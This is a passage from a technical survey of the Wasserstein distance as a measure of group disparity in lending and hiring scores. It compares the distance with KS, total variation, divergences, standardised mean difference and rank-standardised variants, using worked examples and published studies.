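Becker and colleagues use a similar split but reverse the signs, so their positive part favours the protected group. They trained a logistic regression on data about 1,000 German borrowers and compared women and men who were good risks, using a version of W1 based on ranks. When the model could use sex as an input, the distance was 0.083, and 99% of it was to women's disadvantage. When they removed sex from the inputs, the distance fell to 0.048, and 93% of it was in women's favour. The totals alone would show the improvement but not the change of direction. The new advantage for women may be due to chance,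 however. When Becker and colleagues randomly reshuffled people between the groups, a distance at least that large came up about 32% of the time.

The transport plan can also show where on the scale a disparity lies. Han and colleagues weighted each move in the plan by its length and plotted the result for a model that predicts income from US census data, with no correction for disparity. One group had a surplus of people with scores around 0.5 and 0.9, and those scores would have had to drop to around 0.2 and 0.6 to match the other group's.

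### Tracing the distance to a model's inputs

A lender that finds a large distance will want to know which of the model's inputs account for it. US lenders may not use the protected attribute itself in a lending decision, so they cannot apply a different correction to each group. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose identifying the inputs that contribute most to the distance, so that the lender can adjust the model through those inputs.

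The method starts from an existing technique that explains each person's score by assigning a contribution to each input. One such technique, partial dependence, fixes one input at the person's own value, lets the others vary as they do in the population, and averages the model's output. Another uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule that divides a total among players according to how much each adds, on average, when they join in random order.

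The auditor then treats the contributions of one input as if they were a score. For income, for example, the auditor sorts the contributions in each group, pairs them in order and averages the differences. The result is a W1 for that input, again with a positive and a negative part.

The distances for individual inputs do not generally add up to the distance for the whole score. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated 20,000 cases with five inputs and trained a risk model on them. W1 for the model's score was 0.153, all of it to the protected group's disadvantage. The distances for the five inputs were 0.086, 0.033, 0.110, 0.029 and 0.058, which add up to 0.316, more than twice the distance for the score. The second input worked entirely in the protected group's favour.

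This happens because inputs can offset each other. In a simpler simulation with two inputs, one favours the unprotected group and the other favours the protected group by the same amount. Each input has a W1 distance of about 0.17, but the distance for the combined score is zero.

An input can affect W1 even if its positive and negative parts balance. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example of two inputs that have the same average in both groups but vary more in the protected group. Each input puts that group ahead on one part of the scale and behind on another. Both do so in the same places, so they reinforce each other, and a model that uses both has a larger W1. If one of the inputs varies more in the unprotected group instead, they cancel out.

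The inputs' net figures do add up to the difference between the groups' mean scores in one simple case, when the inputs are independent and the model adds up a separate term for each one. Even then, the inputs' total distances need not add up to W1.

Miroshnikov and colleagues apply the Shapley rule to the distance itself, so that the attributions always sum exactly to W1. They compute W1 for the joint contribution of every subset of inputs, and credit each input with the average amount by which adding it changes the distance. Some attributions can be negative. The method requires heavy computation, since five inputs have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million. Grouping inputs that depend strongly on one another reduces the number of subsets.

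Additive credits can also mislead. In the simulation with two offsetting inputs, each input adds 0.17 to the distance if it comes first and subtracts 0.17 if it comes second, so both get a credit of zero. A lender looking only at the credits would conclude that neither input mattered, but dropping either one would leave a distance of about 0.17. It is safer to look at the separate distances as well.

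Missing data can also contribute to the distance. If a loan application has an optional question about income, and one group answers it less often, part of the distance may come from differences in income and part from the missing answers. Miroshnikov and colleagues show how to separate the two, which is useful because a lender can fix a badly designed form much more easily than a difference in incomes.

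### How the measure developed

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Wasserstein distance to fairness research, applying it to people rather than to model scores. Dwork and colleagues held that a fair system treats similar people similarly. If d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, their chances of a given outcome may differ by at most d(x, y). They then asked how unequal two groups' outcomes could still be under such a system.

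If a system follows the principle, the groups' rates can differ by no more than the earth mover's distance between the groups. We can pair members of one group with members of the other so that the average distance d within pairs is as small as possible, and this average is the earth mover's distance. Within each pair, the chances differ by at most d, so the group averages differ by at most the average of d over all pairs. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some system that follows the principle reaches this limit.

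In the twenty-person example, let d be the difference between two applicants' scores divided by 100. The earth mover's distance is then 0.09. An employer could follow the principle by holding a lottery in which an applicant with a score of 60 has a 60% chance of selection, and so on. On average, this lottery would select 60% of the unprotected group and 51% of the protected group, a gap of 0.09. An employer with a threshold of 70 has a gap of 0.2. This gap is above the 0.09 limit because a threshold breaks the principle. Applicants with scores of 60 and 70 are only 0.1 apart, but the first is certain to fail and the second is certain to pass.

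Dwork and colleagues thought that treating similar people similarly was not enough when two groups are far apart, because the groups could still receive very different outcomes. For such cases, they proposed mapping one group onto the other at the lowest total distance, then using that mapping to choose outcomes. Later methods for repairing scores use the same basic idea.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* uses the earth mover's distance for numerical outcomes and the total variation distance for categories. A year later, Jiang and colleagues applied W1 to a classifier's scores and also used it in training. To the usual measure of prediction error, they added a penalty that grows with the distance between the groups' scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues then argued for measuring the score rather than its input data, because decisions depend on the score. They also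 extended the theorem of Dwork and colleagues to continuous distributions whose values have upper and lower limits.

Han and colleagues introduced the "area between cumulative density function curves", or ABCC:

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

F₀ and F₁ are the two groups' distribution functions, so this is W1 for a score between 0 and 1, as the paper's appendix confirms. It would be 0.09 for the twenty applicants. Jiang and colleagues began their argument for it with the transport problem. Han and colleagues began with the properties a good measure should have, including being zero if and only if demographic parity holds for the whole score, and found the link to transport afterwards.

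Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, describe W1 as the average disparity over the decision policies that a business might adopt. They place it in a larger family of measures, which can give some thresholds more weight or replace the rate gap with another comparison, such as the logarithm of the adverse impact ratio. That logarithm is infinite when the ratio is zero, as happens in the twenty-person example at a threshold of 80, where no protected applicant passes. In credit scoring, *findr* (2026) presents a model that combines an interpretable formula with a neural network and has a Wasserstein penalty on its whole probability score. The paper argues that a correction at one fixed threshold does not control the rest of the distribution.

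### More than two groups

W1 compares two distributions, so an auditor with three or more groups has to combine several distances. Suppose a third group of ten people applies to the same employer, and each scores 30 points less than the person at the same rank in the unprotected group. The third group's distance is 30 points from the unprotected group and 21 from the original protected group. The distance between the first two groups is still 9.

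Han and colleagues average the distance over all pairs of groups, and Jiang and colleagues sum it. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* uses the largest distance between any two groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues compare each protected group only with the unprotected group and take a weighted average of the distances.

Another approach is to measure how far each group is from a common middle distribution, the barycentre. Jiang and colleagues define it as the distribution with the smallest average W1 to the groups, weighted by group size. Moving every group to it achieves parity with the fewest expected changes to decisions. With three groups of equal size, the barycentre's score at each rank is the median of the three groups' scores at that rank, which in this example is always the original protected group's score. With two groups of unequal size, the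 barycentre is the larger group's distribution, so this repair moves only the smaller group. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) also measures distances from a barycentre, but uses W2.

| Way of combining the distances | Result for the three groups, in points |
|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 20 |
| Sum over all pairs, each counted once | 60 |
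| Largest pair | 30 |
| Average distance from the unprotected group, equal weights | 19.5 |
| Average distance from the barycentre, equal weights | 10 |

All five are zero only if every group has the same distribution, but otherwise they are not interchangeable, and a figure for several groups means little unless the auditor explains how it was combined. The weights also affect the result. If the third group made up 1% of all protected applicants and the weights followed group size, the average distance from the unprotected group would be 9.2 points, hardly more than if the third group had not applied, while the largest distance between any two groups would still be 30 points.

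## Other distances and summary differences

W1 is one of several ways to summarize a comparison of two groups' scores in a single number. Most other statistical distances ignore how many points separate the scores. People who test lending models often use the difference between the groups' averages, which is simpler.

### The largest rate gap

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest rate gap, in absolute value, at any threshold:

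KS = max over t of |F_U(t) − F_P(t)|

In the twenty-person example, the gap between selection rates is largest for thresholds above 60 and up to 80, where it is 0.2, so KS is 0.2. This guarantees the employer that the two selection rates will differ by at most 20 percentage points at any threshold, which W1 does not. W1 divided by the length of the scale, 0.09 here, is the average gap, so it is never larger than KS, which is the maximum gap.

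KS does not depend on how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores x and everyone in the other scores x + ε, W1 is ε, but KS is 1 for any ε > 0. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues use this example to argue for W1. They want a measure that shrinks to zero as two groups' incomes approach each other, and that changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

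Requiring a distance to be small when everyone in one group scores x and everyone in the other scores x + ε is sensible for incomes or interest rates, where a tiny difference hardly matters. It is less convincing when scores are compared with a pass mark, because a threshold between x and x + ε would select everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

KS is also less sensitive to differences at the ends of the distributions than near the centre, as *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on validating AI methods in physics, notes. When the cut-off is near the top of the scale, few people in either group pass, so the gap between the two pass rates has to be small. If 2% of the unprotected group and 0.2% of the protected group pass, the selection-rate ratio is only 0.1, but the gap is 0.018. Any larger gap in the middle of the scale would determine KS instead. A low KS value is therefore little reassurance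 for an employer with very few vacancies.

### Total variation

The total variation distance compares how many people have each score:

TV = ½ Σ |p_U(x) − p_P(x)|

Here p_U(x) and p_P(x) are the shares of the unprotected and protected groups that score x. For continuous scores, densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. In the example, the protected group has one more person than the unprotected group at each of the scores 20 and 60, and one fewer at each of 80 and 90. Two people in ten would have to change score to make the groups match, so TV is 0.2.

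Total variation (TV) does not depend on how far scores would have to move to make the two groups' distributions match. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as a special case of the Wasserstein distance in which every move counts the same. If everyone in one group scores 60, TV is 1 whether everyone in the other group scores 59 or 10. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that TV can be too crude a comparison for this reason, especially when many people share the same value.

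TV is also the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), which compares several distances in a study of fairness, interprets a value of 0.1 as a difference of at most 10% on any event. KS covers only events of the form "scores at or below t", so it cannot exceed TV. The two are equal for the twenty applicants but not for the earlier groups of four, which score 20, 30, 80 and 90 (unprotected) and 40, 50, 60 and 70 (protected). For those groups, KS is 0.5, but TV is 1 because an employer who accepted only people scoring from 40 to 70 would take the whole protected group and nobody else. No single threshold could separate the groups completely, so TV overstates the disparity for an auditor who cares only about thresholds.

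Han and colleagues propose the "area between probability density function curves", or ABPC, alongside the ABCC measure that equals W1. ABPC omits the factor of one half used in the usual definition of total variation, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.4 for the twenty applicants. Han and colleagues also call ABPC total variation, so values reported under that name in different papers can differ by a factor of two.

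TV has a more serious problem with finely graded scores. If the employer adds half a point to every protected applicant's score, KS stays at 0.2 and W1 falls from 9 points to 8.7, but TV jumps from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 because the two groups no longer share any scores. To avoid such results, an auditor has to sort the scores into bands or smooth them into density curves first, and the answer then depends partly on the band width or the amount of smoothing.

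### Divergences, and groups that do not overlap

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. It measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which group comes first. If an employer with a score threshold of 70 selects 40% of the unprotected group and 20% of the protected group, the divergence between these outcomes is 0.105 with the unprotected group first and 0.092 with the protected group first, using natural logarithms.

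KL is infinite if the first group has people at a score where the second has none. For the twenty applicants' full scores, it is infinite in both directions, because the only applicant who scored 20 was protected and the two who scored 80 and 90 were unprotected. The scores of large groups of real applicants nearly always overlap, but a single score that occurs in only one group is enough to make KL useless without smoothing.

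The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each group with an equal mixture of the two, M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. For the twenty applicants, it is 0.11. Like TV, it needs densities when the scores are continuous. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of randomness in language models, fits a smooth curve to each sample and calculates the divergence from the curves' values at 512 points.

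Once the groups have no scores in common, JS stays at log 2 however far apart the scores are. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training generative models, showed this with two parallel lines a distance θ apart. As the lines approach each other, W1 shrinks with θ. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows that KL stays infinite and JS stays at log 2 until the lines meet, when both drop to zero. Bell curves that overlap slightly behave similarly. In *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), JS levels off as one curve moves away from the other, while W1 keeps growing by the size of the shift.

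This matters when a developer penalises disparity during training. If the groups' scores start far apart, a W1 penalty falls with every step that brings them closer. A JS penalty barely changes until the scores begin to overlap, so before then it gives the training procedure almost no guidance.

### The energy distance

The energy distance also uses the rate gap at every threshold, but squares it. Franks and Miroshnikov include it in their family of fairness measures. Its square is

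E² = 2 ∫ (F_U(t) − F_P(t))² dt

For the twenty applicants, the gap is 0.1 over 50 points of the scale and 0.2 over another 20, so E² is 2 × (50 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.04), or 2.6 points. Comparing applicants in pairs gives the same figure. The average difference is 19.8 points between two applicants drawn from different groups, 19.6 between two drawn from the unprotected group, and 17.4 between two drawn from the protected group, where the within-group averages include draws that pick the same person twice. Twice the first average minus the other two is 2.6.

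Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. A gap of 0.1 over 90 points of the scale and a gap of 0.9 over 10 points both produce a W1 of 9 points, but E² is 1.8 in the first case and 16.2 in the second. An auditor who is more worried about a few very unequal thresholds than about many slightly unequal ones may prefer E². When two groups' scores do not overlap, E², like W1, keeps growing as the groups move apart. The main disadvantage of E² is that a value such as 2.6 points has no simple interpretation, either as a distance that people must move or as a difference in selection rates.

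### The standardised mean difference

CRA's *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide by fair-lending consultants, describes the difference in average scores as the most common way to compare groups' score distributions. Analysts often divide it by a standard deviation, which gives the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean_U − mean_P) ÷ standard deviation

For the twenty applicants, the means differ by 9 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 17.5, so the SMD is 0.52. Because the units cancel, an analyst can compare a gap in credit scores with a gap in interest rates. Personnel psychologists use the same statistic for employment tests, usually calling it Cohen's d. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), a paper on fairness research and US lending law, notes that the SMD also has precedent in credit.

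Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) gives a detailed example of the SMD in use. Upstart, a US lending platform, used information about applicants' education in its model, and two advocacy groups feared that this would lead to discrimination. They and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. To calculate the SMD, the firm divides the difference in group means by the standard deviation of the whole population, which would also give about 0.52 for the twenty applicants. It recommends the selection-rate ratio for approvals, and the SMD for outcomes on a numerical scale, such as interest rates, and for scores that a lender combines with other factors.

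Testing Upstart's process required both measures. A model predicted each applicant's risk, a pricing step turned the risk into an interest rate, and the lender refused anyone whose rate was above its maximum. Relman Colfax ran applicants from the first quarter of 2021 through all three steps, with the same loan amount and term for everyone. It treated an SMD above 0.30 or a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter in practice, and reported that many lenders use these limits internally. The approval ratio for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90. The SMDs for their predicted default risk and interest rates were both below 0.30, so checking only the SMDs would have missed the disparity in approvals.

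According to CRA, no regulator has set either limit. The two limits are not equivalent. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means 0.30 standard deviations apart. A lender that approves 90% of the unprotected group will approve about 84% of the protected group, a ratio of 0.93. If it approves only 50% of the unprotected group, it will approve about 38% of the protected group, and the ratio of 0.76 fails even the four-fifths rule.

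### The probability of outscoring

A second simple summary is the probability that a randomly chosen unprotected person scores higher than a randomly chosen protected person, with ties counted as half:

P(U > P) + ½ P(U = P)

The twenty applicants form 100 pairs with one person from each group. The unprotected applicant scores higher in 55 pairs, the two tie in 16, and the protected applicant scores higher in 29. Counting each tie as half, the probability is 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to outscore the other, and a value below 0.5 means that the protected group tends to score higher.

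Most people can understand this figure without training in statistics, but it depends only on who scores higher, not by how much. If the best unprotected applicant had scored 71 instead of 90, the figure would still be 0.63, because 71 also beats every protected score.

### Equal centres and unequal spreads

Both summaries can miss a disparity completely. W1 between the two groups of four is 20 points, but their averages are equal, so the SMD is zero. The unprotected person scores higher in eight of the 16 possible pairs and lower in the other eight, so the probability of outscoring is 0.5.

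The same can happen with smooth distributions. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50, and the standard deviation is 20 in the unprotected group and 10 in the protected group. The SMD is again zero and the probability of outscoring is 0.5. At a threshold of 70, the employer selects about 16% of the unprotected group but only 2% of the protected group.

It can also happen when a developer trains a model to close the gap in averages. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from the Adult data set, which comes from the US census. The mean scores of men and women differed by 25.9 percentage points, and adding a penalty on that difference reduced it to 1.3 points. The rate gap at the decision threshold fell much less, from 21.8 to 15.6 points, and total variation fell only from 0.49 to 0.40.

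Total variation can err in the opposite direction, by overstating a disparity. Han and colleagues trained another model against a second network that tried to guess people's sex from the scores. The rate gap fell to 0.3 points and the mean gap to 0.6, but total variation still averaged 0.44 and varied widely between runs. The model's accuracy was 76%, about what it would have achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Total variation was probably high because the model gave nearly everyone almost the same score, and total variation counts even tiny differences between scores in full.

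### Three measures on the same census data

Ferrara (2026) compares three of these measures in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, using an income model trained on California census data. The table first appeared in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023). Each figure is an average over 100 random samples.

| Pair of groups | Classifier AUC | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
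| Asian–Other | 0.709 | 0.338 | 0.256 |
| White–Other | 0.675 | 0.282 | 0.209 |
| Other–Black | 0.628 | 0.216 | 0.143 |
| Asian–Mixed | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.128 |
| Other–Mixed | 0.593 | 0.169 | 0.117 |
| Asian–Black | 0.587 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| White–Black | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| White–Mixed | 0.546 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Black–Mixed | 0.523 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a classifier can guess someone's group from the model's score. If the classifier can only learn that higher scores point to one group, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of that group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. A more flexible classifier could also detect a difference in spread, by learning that middling scores point to one group. The original table labels the KS column as p-values, but the figures must be distances, because they are largest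 where the other measures are largest, and p-values would be close to zero there.

AUC and Wasserstein rank the nine pairs identically. KS gives the same order except that it swaps Asian–Mixed and Other–Mixed, whose KS values differ by 0.01, little more than the variation between samples. The three measures agree slightly less for a model that predicts whether people have moved house in the past year. White–Mixed ranks second by AUC, third by KS and fourth by Wasserstein, although the leading pairs again have similar values.

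Such agreement is expected if one group in each pair is ahead along most of the scale. It does not show that the measures would agree for groups with the same centre but different spreads.

Two measures that produce the same ranking can still lead to different conclusions about whether a pair violates demographic parity. In the comparison, an AUC below 0.55 or a Wasserstein distance below 0.05 counts as no violation. The White–Mixed pair on the income data has an AUC of 0.546 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.058, so it counts as a violation only by Wasserstein distance.

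### The measures side by side

The example column gives each measure's value for the twenty applicants. The last column assumes finely graded scores.

| Measure | Example | What zero means | Units | Does the size of a score difference count? | What the auditor must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 9 | Same distribution | Points of score | Yes | Distribution functions |
| KS | 0.2 | Same distribution | Share of people | No | Distribution functions |
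| Total variation | 0.2 | Same distribution | Share of people | No | Densities |
| ABPC | 0.4 | Same distribution | Twice a share of people | No | Densities |
| KL divergence | Infinite | Same distribution | None; no upper limit | No | Densities, including where one group is rare |
| JS divergence | 0.11 | Same distribution | None; at most log 2 | No | Densities |
| Squared energy distance | 2.6 | Same distribution | Points of score | Yes | Distribution functions, or average differences between pairs |
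| SMD | 0.52 | Equal means | Standard deviations | Yes | Two means and a standard deviation |
| Probability of outscoring | 0.63 | The protected group always scores higher; 0.5 means neither group tends to | Probability | No | The order of the scores |

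## Rescaled scores and the weighting of thresholds

A developer can change the Wasserstein distance between two groups without changing anyone's rank. Suppose the developer of the model that scored the twenty applicants replaces each score s with 10√s. The scale still runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 30 becomes 54.8, 60 becomes 77.5 and 90 becomes 94.9. W1 falls from 9.0 points to 6.2. An employer who used to select at 60 can select at 77.5 and hire the same eleven people, so the selection-rate ratio is still 0.83. Every other ratio that was possible before is also still possible at some threshold.

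The rate gaps have not changed, but they now cover different lengths of the scale. The gap of 0.2, which used to cover the 20 points from 60 to 80, now covers only the 12 points from 77.5 to 89.4. Replacing s with s²/100 has the opposite effect and raises W1 to 10.5.

A developer who wanted to hide the disparity could reduce W1 much more than a square root does. The two groups' selection rates are equal at thresholds up to 20 and above 90, so the developer could stretch those two parts of the scale and squeeze everyone's scores into the range between them. If 20 became 80, 90 became 87 and the scores between them kept their relative positions, W1 would be 0.9 points. Becker and colleagues warn of this kind of masking, which doesn't reduce the model's accuracy or improve the disadvantaged group's ranking.

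Rescaling can even change which group has the higher average. In the earlier example, the unprotected group's scores of 20, 30, 80 and 90 and the protected group's scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 both average 55. If each score s is replaced with 10√s, the protected group's average is 2.8 points higher. If it is replaced with s²/100, the unprotected group's average is 8 points higher.

### Should a measure respond to rescaling?

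Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a fault. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues require a measure to change under any increasing transformation of the scores other than a shift, which adds the same amount to every score. W1 meets this requirement because, if everyone in one group scores x and everyone in the other scores y, W1 is |x − y|, and only a shift preserves that difference for every x and y. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold, stays the same under every continuous increasing transformation, and they consider this a flaw.

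The case for a measure that depends on the scale of the scores is strongest when the score is something people receive, such as a salary. If one group earns $50,000 and the other $40,000, doubling every salary doubles the difference in dollars, and a measure of income inequality should reflect that. The square roots of those salaries, about 224 and 200, are not amounts anyone is paid.

To make results comparable, Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest dividing W1 by a reference length, which can be the upper limit of a bounded score or twice the standard deviation of an unbounded one. This corrects for a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, but is less effective when the shape of the scale changes. The applicants' scores have an upper limit of 100 before and after the square root, so dividing by that limit still gives a result that falls from 0.090 to 0.062. Dividing by twice the standard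 deviation of all twenty scores works better here, giving 0.26 before the square root and 0.25 after. But a developer could reduce that figure to about 0.10 by stretching the interval between 50 and 60 far enough.

Han and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that different values of a measure should represent different levels of unfairness, and that nobody can use those values to compare two models if rescaling the scores changes them. They therefore make invariance one of their two criteria for a good measure. Their ABPC, the area between the two groups' density curves, meets this criterion, but their ABCC, which equals W1, does not. The properties they prove for ABCC include continuity but not invariance.

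The case for comparability is sound, but the formal definition is stricter than necessary. It requires invariance under every invertible transformation, including those that change the order of applicants. Suppose the developer swaps the scores of 20 and 90 and leaves the rest alone. The lowest-scoring protected applicant moves to the top, the highest-scoring unprotected applicant moves to the bottom, and the protected group is now ahead by 5 points on average, yet ABPC stays at 0.4. An auditor who cares about thresholds needs invariance only under transformations that preserve the order, which KS already provides.

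ABPC can also lose its invariance in practice. Han and colleagues estimate the densities by replacing each score with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. If the bumps have a fixed width in score points, compressing the scale makes the two groups' estimated curves overlap more, and the estimated ABPC falls.

Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, keep the Wasserstein distance but apply it to ranks. They point out that a logistic regression offers two natural scores, a probability and the log-odds from which it is calculated. Both rank people identically, and users of the score would adapt to either, so people would probably be treated the same. But W1 depends on which score is used. The difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 is twice that between 0.90 and 0.95, but in log-odds it is only about half as large (0.41 against 0.75). A developer could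 therefore change the reported disparity by choosing which score to publish. Using ranks prevents this, and also allows comparisons between models with different score ranges, or of one model over time.

Practice has not settled on ranks: the Wasserstein penalty in *findr* applies to the default probabilities themselves.

### Which uses favour which measure

The best measure depends on how the score is used. If an employer only takes applicants from the top of a list, the distances between their scores do not affect anyone, and a measure that changes with the scale can mislead. If the score is a price or a payment, a measure based on ranks would ignore the size of the difference, which is what people care about. If a lender charged everyone in one group 6.00% and everyone in another 6.01%, a rank-based measure would show the groups as completely separated, although the second group would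 pay only one dollar more a year per $10,000 borrowed.

Many scores fall between these cases, because a lender turns the score into a price. The case study in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) assumes an interest rate of 4% for credit scores of 750 or more, 6% from 700, 8% from 650, 12% from 600 and 18% below 600. Raising a score from 640 to 660 therefore lowers the rate by four percentage points, while raising it from 760 to 780 does not change the rate. Neither W1 on the scores nor W1 on the ranks reflects this difference.

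The auditor can instead convert each score into an interest rate before calculating W1. Suppose four unprotected borrowers score 620, 660, 710 and 760, and four protected ones score 590, 640, 690 and 740. W1 is 22.5 points when calculated on the scores and 3.5 percentage points when calculated on the rates. The second figure is in units that matter to borrowers, and rescaling the scores cannot mask it, because the lender would have to adjust the schedule to keep charging the same rates. Converting to rates first seems to meet both sides' main concerns.

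One score may need more than one measurement. Atif and Giudici (2026) note in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that predicted probabilities in lending can influence reviews, rankings, prices and internal monitoring before anyone makes a final decision.

### The rank-standardised distance

Becker and colleagues propose replacing each person's score with their rank in the whole population, scaled from 0 to 1, and then taking W1 between the two groups' ranks. The result is the average absolute difference between the groups' selection rates across all thresholds, with thresholds spaced evenly by the share of the population they select.

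On a scale from 0 to 1, W1 is the average rate gap at a threshold drawn uniformly at random. A uniform draw from the rank scale picks a random place in the population, and the person at that place has some score. Drawing a threshold uniformly from the ranks is therefore the same as picking a person at random and using that person's score as the threshold:

rank-standardised distance = ∫ |Δ(t)| f(t) dt

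Here Δ(t) is the rate gap at threshold t and f is the density of scores in the whole population. Ordinary W1 weights every point of score equally, while the rank-standardised distance weights every person equally. The rank-standardised distance therefore counts a rate gap more heavily where scores are crowded and a small change in the threshold affects many people. Becker and colleagues found that, for one income model, the choice of weights determined which of two error gaps looked larger.

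The calculation for the twenty applicants uses one row per score. Becker and colleagues reject people who score exactly at the threshold, so the table gives the gap both with those people selected and with them rejected.

| Threshold | Applicants with that score | Rate gap, ties rejected | Rate gap, ties selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
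| 50 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average over the twenty applicants | | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Both averages stay the same if the developer replaces the scores with 10√s.

Ties can matter much more than this. Franks and Miroshnikov consider two groups of equal size, one in which everyone scores 0 and another whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap is 0.75 if people exactly at the threshold are rejected and 0.25 if they are selected. A real model could produce something similar if it gave a score of zero to everyone without a credit history.

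The formula that Becker and colleagues prove for continuous scores also fails in such cases. It defines a person's rank as the share of the population scoring at or below them. With ties, W1 between those ranks is the smaller figure, even though Becker and colleagues' definition counts people at the threshold as rejected. Franks and Miroshnikov correct the formula by using the share scoring strictly below each person.

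With two groups and no ties, the rank-standardised distance cannot exceed 0.5, even if everyone in one group outranks everyone in the other, because a threshold drawn at random from people's scores often falls where the gap is small. The applicants' distance of 0.14 is therefore more than a quarter of the maximum. If one group has a larger share of its members above every threshold, the distance equals the probability that a random member of that group outscores a random member of the other, minus one half. For the applicants that would be 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, halfway between the two figures in the table.

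A drawback of ranks is that, unlike scores, they depend on who else is in the population. Suppose ten more people from a third group apply, each scoring 30 points less than the unprotected applicant who has the same place within their own group. The scores of the unprotected and protected applicants don't change, so W1 between them is still 9 points. But more of the randomly drawn thresholds now fall at the bottom of the scale, where the gap is small or zero, so the rank-standardised distance falls from 0.14 to 0.12. An auditor who monitors a model over several years should therefore keep the reference population fixed, or check how much of any change in the result is explained by a change in the pool.

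### A general weighted average

Equal weight for every point and equal weight for every person are two choices among many. The general formula behind the family of measures from Franks and Miroshnikov leaves the choice open. In terms of selection rates, it is

disparity = ∫ c(a_U(t), a_P(t)) w(t) dt

Here a_U(t) and a_P(t) are the selection rates of the unprotected and protected groups at threshold t. The function c assigns a penalty to the difference between the two rates, and the weights w(t) give the importance of each threshold and add up to 1. If all the weight is on a few thresholds, a sum replaces the integral.

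The results for the twenty applicants vary greatly with the weights given to the thresholds when disparity at each threshold is measured by the size of the gap in selection rates. Applicants who score exactly at the threshold are selected unless the table states otherwise.

| Weights | Average rate gap |
|---|---|
| Equal for every point from 0 to 100 | 0.09 |
| Equal for every applicant, ties rejected | 0.14 |
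| Equal for every applicant, ties selected | 0.12 |
| Equal for every point from 50 to 70 | 0.15 |
| Equal for every selected share from 10% to 30% of applicants | 0.20 |
| All on a threshold of 60 | 0.10 |
| All on a threshold of 70 | 0.20 |

The first row is W1 divided by the length of the scale, and the next two are the rank-standardised distance. The fourth is for an employer who knows what range the threshold will fall in. The fifth is for an employer who knows roughly how many people it will hire, but not what score that will require. Franks and Miroshnikov handle this case by weighting ranks instead of scores.

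The formula gives the ordinary rate gap when all the weight is on one threshold. If the disparity at each threshold is instead defined as 1 minus the selection-rate ratio, putting all the weight on 60 gives 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. The four-fifths rule sets a limit of 0.2 on this figure. The ratio test therefore fits the formula too, although averaging ratios over many thresholds creates other problems.

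Squaring the rate gap and weighting by population gives the Cramér–von Mises statistic, apart from a factor for sample size. Atif and Giudici use it to compare two groups' prediction errors (the distances between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) instead of their scores.

Franks and Miroshnikov prove that any weighted average of the rate gap across thresholds equals the W1 distance after a rescaling that replaces each score with the total weight on thresholds below it. For example, calculating W1 on 10√s gives the same result as weighting each threshold t on the original scale in proportion to 1/√t, which makes a threshold near 20 count about twice as much as one near 90. Choosing a scale is therefore equivalent to choosing weights, so an auditor who calculates W1 on whatever scores the developer supplies lets the developer choose the weights.

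Sometimes the weights describe a real process. If a lender sets its threshold each month according to its funding costs, for example, w(t) is the probability of each threshold. Franks and Miroshnikov require that whatever drives the threshold be independent of the applicants' data. An example from Han and colleagues would fail this condition because a doctor changes the threshold for a diagnosis according to the patient's family history. If family history differs between groups, so does the threshold, and no average over shared thresholds measures the resulting gap. Their other example, a college whose threshold changes with the number of places and applicants, is closer to what the formula assumes.

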